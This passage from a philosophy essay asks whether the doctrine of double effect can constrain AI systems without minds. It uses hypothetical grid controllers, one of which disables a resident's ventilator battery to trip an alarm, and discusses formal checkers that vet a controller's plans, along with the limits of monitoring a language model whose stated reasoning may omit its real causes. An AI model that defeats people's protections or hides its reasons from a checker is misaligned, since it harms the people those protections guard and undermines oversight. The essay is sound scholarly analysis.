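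But part of Nagel's account can still apply to systems without minds if the constraint forbids conduct guided by harm, whether or not the guidance amounts to an intention. A battery protects the resident from the rerouting controller but not from the searching controller in the alarm case. So she has a reason to fear the searching kind even if it has no mind, because her precautions become obstacles for it to get around. This reason is narrower than Nagel's, since it barely applies to a resident who can't protect herself and doesn't explain why the child's cry should have stopped you from twisting harder.

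### Machines that should do whatever is best

Suppose the means principle requires real intentions and machines have none. In *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing* (2017), Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue that autonomous machines are then closer to natural disasters than to people. As Woollard reports their argument, agents must act intentionally, which means acting for a reason. This requires an attitude such as belief or desire, and these attitudes require consciousness, which machines lack, at least for the near future. So it makes no sense to praise or blame a machine, and the only moral claims that apply to its conduct concern how good or bad the results are. The best state of the world is therefore one where machines act as maximising consequentialists, always producing the best total outcome.

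By this reasoning, the grid controller should cut the power in both cases and disable the battery in the alarm case, since five survivors are better than one. These acts would be right for the machine, or at least what we should hope it does, even where they would be wrong for a person.

The premise about consciousness is disputable. The philosopher Christian List, for example, thinks that driverless cars have beliefs and desires in the way that companies do, and that engineers could feasibly design them to make moral judgments. But the conclusion doesn't follow even if the premise is true. Woollard discusses Geoff Keeling's case of a motorcyclist skidding toward a crowd. A driverless car can either brake, in which case the crowd will die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, which will kill him and save the crowd. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require the car to intervene.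 Woollard doubts this if the car is empty, because it has no life of its own to protect and its programmers have to program some response anyway.

She leaves open whether killing the motorcyclist would be permissible, which is the harder question for Talbot and his co-authors. Without a driver, the burden on the driver is no longer a reason against ramming the motorcyclist, but he can still object to being killed to save others. People may have a claim to protection from a car even if nobody can blame it, and a theory of machine conduct that counts only total harm cannot account for such a claim.

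A consequentialist can reply that the totals include the fear people would feel if machines treated them as available for use. If residents stopped using ventilators at home because they didn't trust the grid, more of them might die. This may be true, but it makes the resident's protection depend on other people finding out what happened to her. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* draws on Philippa Foot's and Thomson's work on the trolley problem to defend a more direct alternative. It distinguishes people involved in a dangerous situation from those who are not, and defends this approach as ethically and practically better than minimising harm alone.

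### The people who build and deploy them

Talbot, Jenkins and Purves don't infer that people should build consequentialist machines. As The Philosophers' Magazine's *Robot Ethics 2.0* puts their position, humans are moral agents, so it may be wrong for them to create robots that act in this way. Woollard quotes their example of a machine that will kill a woman called Agatha. They find it hard to see how designing and deploying it would be less wrong than killing her yourself. (They also argue that under some kinds of uncertainty it is permissible to build a consequentialist robot even if consequentialism is false.)

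In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, Woollard adapts a case of Kamm's that supports putting a constraint on self-driving cars. A car is taking a passenger to hospital down a narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped in front of it. The car can drive over him or stop, and if it stops the passenger will die. Woollard thinks it should stop, as a trolley driver would have to. We treat the trolley as an extension of its driver, who kills the pedestrian even if he only fails to brake.

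With one life on each side, maximising would favour neither option, so the case conflicts with consequentialism only if there are two passengers. The pedestrian's death is also a side effect, since it does nothing for the passenger. The example supports a constraint against *doing* harm but leaves open whether there is a further constraint against harming someone as a means. Still, if people can do harm through a machine, they can presumably also use someone as a means through one.

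In one of Quinn's cases, a train is carrying you to rescue five people, and you see a man trapped on the track. You could stop the train, but by the time anyone had freed him it would be too late for the five. Quinn thought that if you let the train run on, you do harm through it, because you control it and want it to continue for the sake of the five. Woollard gives counterexamples to show that control and intention are not enough for doing harm, and that intention is not required. If you could stop a log rolling toward your enemy with a stone but leave it because you want him hurt, you only allow the harm. If your car skids toward a pedestrian and you are too frightened to steer, you do harm without intending anything. She concludes that our ideas about whose act a vehicle's movement is depend partly on convention, and that we have no settled convention yet for driverless cars.

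Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, relies on delegation instead. She argues that we can trace responsibility to the people who decided to delegate to the system, even for harms they didn't foresee. These people include the user who sets it to work and, earlier, those who designed and approved it. They deserve blame if they were negligent or if the system's purpose didn't morally justify the risk it imposed on others. In the alarm case, they would include the operator and the controller's engineers.

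One of Porter's examples resembles the tactical bomber case. An army sends a missile to find and destroy a terrorist cell's munitions factory, and the debris contaminates the only clean water in a village below. Suppose instead that the missile's software had chosen to contaminate the water because it calculated that the villagers' thirst would force the cell to surrender. The commanders neither intended nor foresaw either result. On Porter's account, they are responsible for both in the same way, and whether they are to blame depends on how carefully they considered the risk. Yet the villagers in the second case seem to have suffered a further wrong.

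If the means principle constrains only the intentions of designers and deployers, it does not apply when a machine devises the harmful means for itself. If nobody at the city thought of the ventilator, nobody there aimed at its failure, so the city at most took an unjustified risk. A city council that would never send an engineer to stop the ventilator could then get the benefit of stopping it by installing a controller and not asking how it works. The council might be culpable for its ignorance, but being careless about whether a machine will use people is a different wrong from using them.

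The gap narrows once the council learns what the controller does. If council members read the logs and leave the system running because it saves lives, they resemble Quinn's passenger who doesn't pull the cord. They also fall under Nagel's remark that you may not let somebody else twist the child's arm because you want the result. Applying the constraint to people therefore works well when a system's behaviour is known, but it works worst for the first person a new system harms.

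### Building the constraint into the machine

Engineers could try to protect that first person by building systems that avoid harming people as a means, whether or not the systems have intentions. Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord describe one way to do this in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017). They write the doctrine's conditions in a formal logic that can represent an agent's beliefs and intentions and the effects of its acts over time. A program can then try to prove that a proposed act satisfies the conditions. They suggest using the logic to build a compliant system from scratch or to add a separate layer that checks another system's proposals. The other system could be a planner or a neural network, as long as it exposes certain information about its model.

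In the rerouting case, the controller would submit a plan in which the cut frees power and the power saves five patients. The death is on a side branch of the plan, and the five lives outweigh it, so the plan passes. In the alarm case, the ventilator's failure lies between the cut and the rescue, so the plan is rejected if the checker's list of harms includes a stopped ventilator. If the list contains only deaths, the plan passes. The engineers who write the list therefore decide how to resolve the closeness problem.

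A language-model controller is harder to check because it has no table of plans to inspect, and its written reasoning can leave out what caused its choice. A checker could instead simulate the proposed action with the resident kept safe and see whether the rescue still works. This requires a model of the grid but not access to the controller's aims, so it would also work on the model-free controller. The check would only be as good as the simulation. If the simulation left out the link between the ventilator and the alarm, the checker would either approve the cut as consistent with the principle or reject it as useless.

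But the hardest thing to explain is why anyone should want this. In both cases one person dies and five live. If the means principle exists because of what aiming at harm does to an agent, installing it in something that has no aims looks pointless, and in the alarm case five patients die as a result. A defender has to appeal to the victim, either to the resident's reason to fear a controller that defeats her precautions or to Woollard's view that the victim's body and belongings are her own. Neither appeal depends on the machine having a mind, but they have to be strong enough to justify leaving five people without power. Someone who thinks only Nagel's explanation could be that strong should say that the checker isn't worth having.

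The checker could also weigh harm used as a means against a plan's benefits instead of forbidding it outright, which fits Quinn's non-absolutist version. The engineers would then have to choose a numerical weight for that harm. If they decided that saving four additional people was not enough to justify using one person, but saving 40 was, they would be settling publicly and in advance a question that human agents usually face alone and in a hurry.

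### Intent in law without a mind

Courts have long dealt with actors whose minds they can't inspect, and with some that have no minds. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ayres and Balkin assume that current AI agents don't have intentions as humans do. In criminal law, copyright and free speech, liability often depends on intention, so companies might escape it by letting software act for them. Ayres and Balkin recommend objective standards, such as whether conduct was reasonable. In copyright, for example, a court could ask whether an AI company had done enough to reduce the risk of infringement, instead of examining each output. Ayres and Balkin want the law to hold the people and companies behind the programs responsible, not the programs themselves.

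In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay describe legal intent as something courts infer from conduct, and sometimes simply impute, to allocate responsibility. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking, but the court held him to what his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing intent to them. Statutes on electronic commerce allow software to form contracts that no human reviews at the time, because the decision to deploy the software supplies the intention.

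Gervais and Nay think the law can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose without making the system a legal person or deciding whether it has a mind. Human principals would answer for the conduct. They also report experiments on whether AI agents keep pursuing an objective after a series of failures, which is close to what the battery test checks for. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) likewise propose a legal fiction for tracing culpability in AI systems. *Law-Following AI* instead proposes designing AI agents to obey the law, which has always been addressed to human beings.

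Imputing an intention is reasonable for deciding who pays or who is bound by a contract, but much less useful for explaining why an act was wrong. If a court attributes an intention to the controller because it thinks someone should answer for the resident's death, that intention can't also explain why the death was a wrong and not a misfortune. Knobe's findings suggest that ordinary judgments about intention may be circular in the same way.

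Objective standards may also blur the distinction that matters here. The resident is equally likely to die in both grid cases and the same five patients benefit, so a court that asked only whether the city had taken reasonable care could treat the controllers alike. American criminal law is finer-grained. The Model Penal Code distinguishes acting with the purpose of causing a result from acting with knowledge that it will happen, which is roughly the difference between the terror bomber and the tactical bomber, but either state of mind is enough for murder. For harms by AI systems, Gervais and Nay favour limited use of recklessness and endangerment offences against the people responsible. Recklessness depends on the risk those people took, not on whether the harm was useful.

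A regulator who wanted to preserve the means principle could require a city to run the battery test before switching the controller on. Suppose the controller disables the battery in the test, and the city installs it anyway because it saves more patients than any alternative. The city then knows that the controller will defeat a resident's protection, and relies on that to save other people. By Quinn's standard the city would be using the resident, and the regulator could act on that without deciding what, if anything, the controller intends.
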